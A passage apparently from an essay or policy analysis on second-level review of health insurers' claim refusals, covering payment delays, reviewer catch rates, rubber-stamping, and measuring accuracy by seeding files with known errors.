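Delay depends on which decisions the reviewer checks. Checking every benefit claim a second time would delay payment of sound ones. Checking only refusals avoids this, but hospital patients can't wait long for the result. According to KFF, the largest insurers typically answer a standard prior authorization request in about a day, so an automatic review that took three weeks would come after many patients had gone home. Requiring the insurer to pay in the meantime would protect patients, but the insurer might never recover the money if its refusal was right.

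The share of errors a reviewer catches, *s*, is also hard to keep high. If 95 of every 100 files are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 95 per cent of the time and finishes long before a careful colleague. Connecticut's small claims court granted debt buyers default judgments even when the documents its own rules required were missing. In the nursing example, each review is worth about $210 if the reviewer catches one error in ten, compared with $1,040 if she catches one in two. A supervisor can measure *s* by slipping 50 files with known errors into the pile and counting how many come back corrected.
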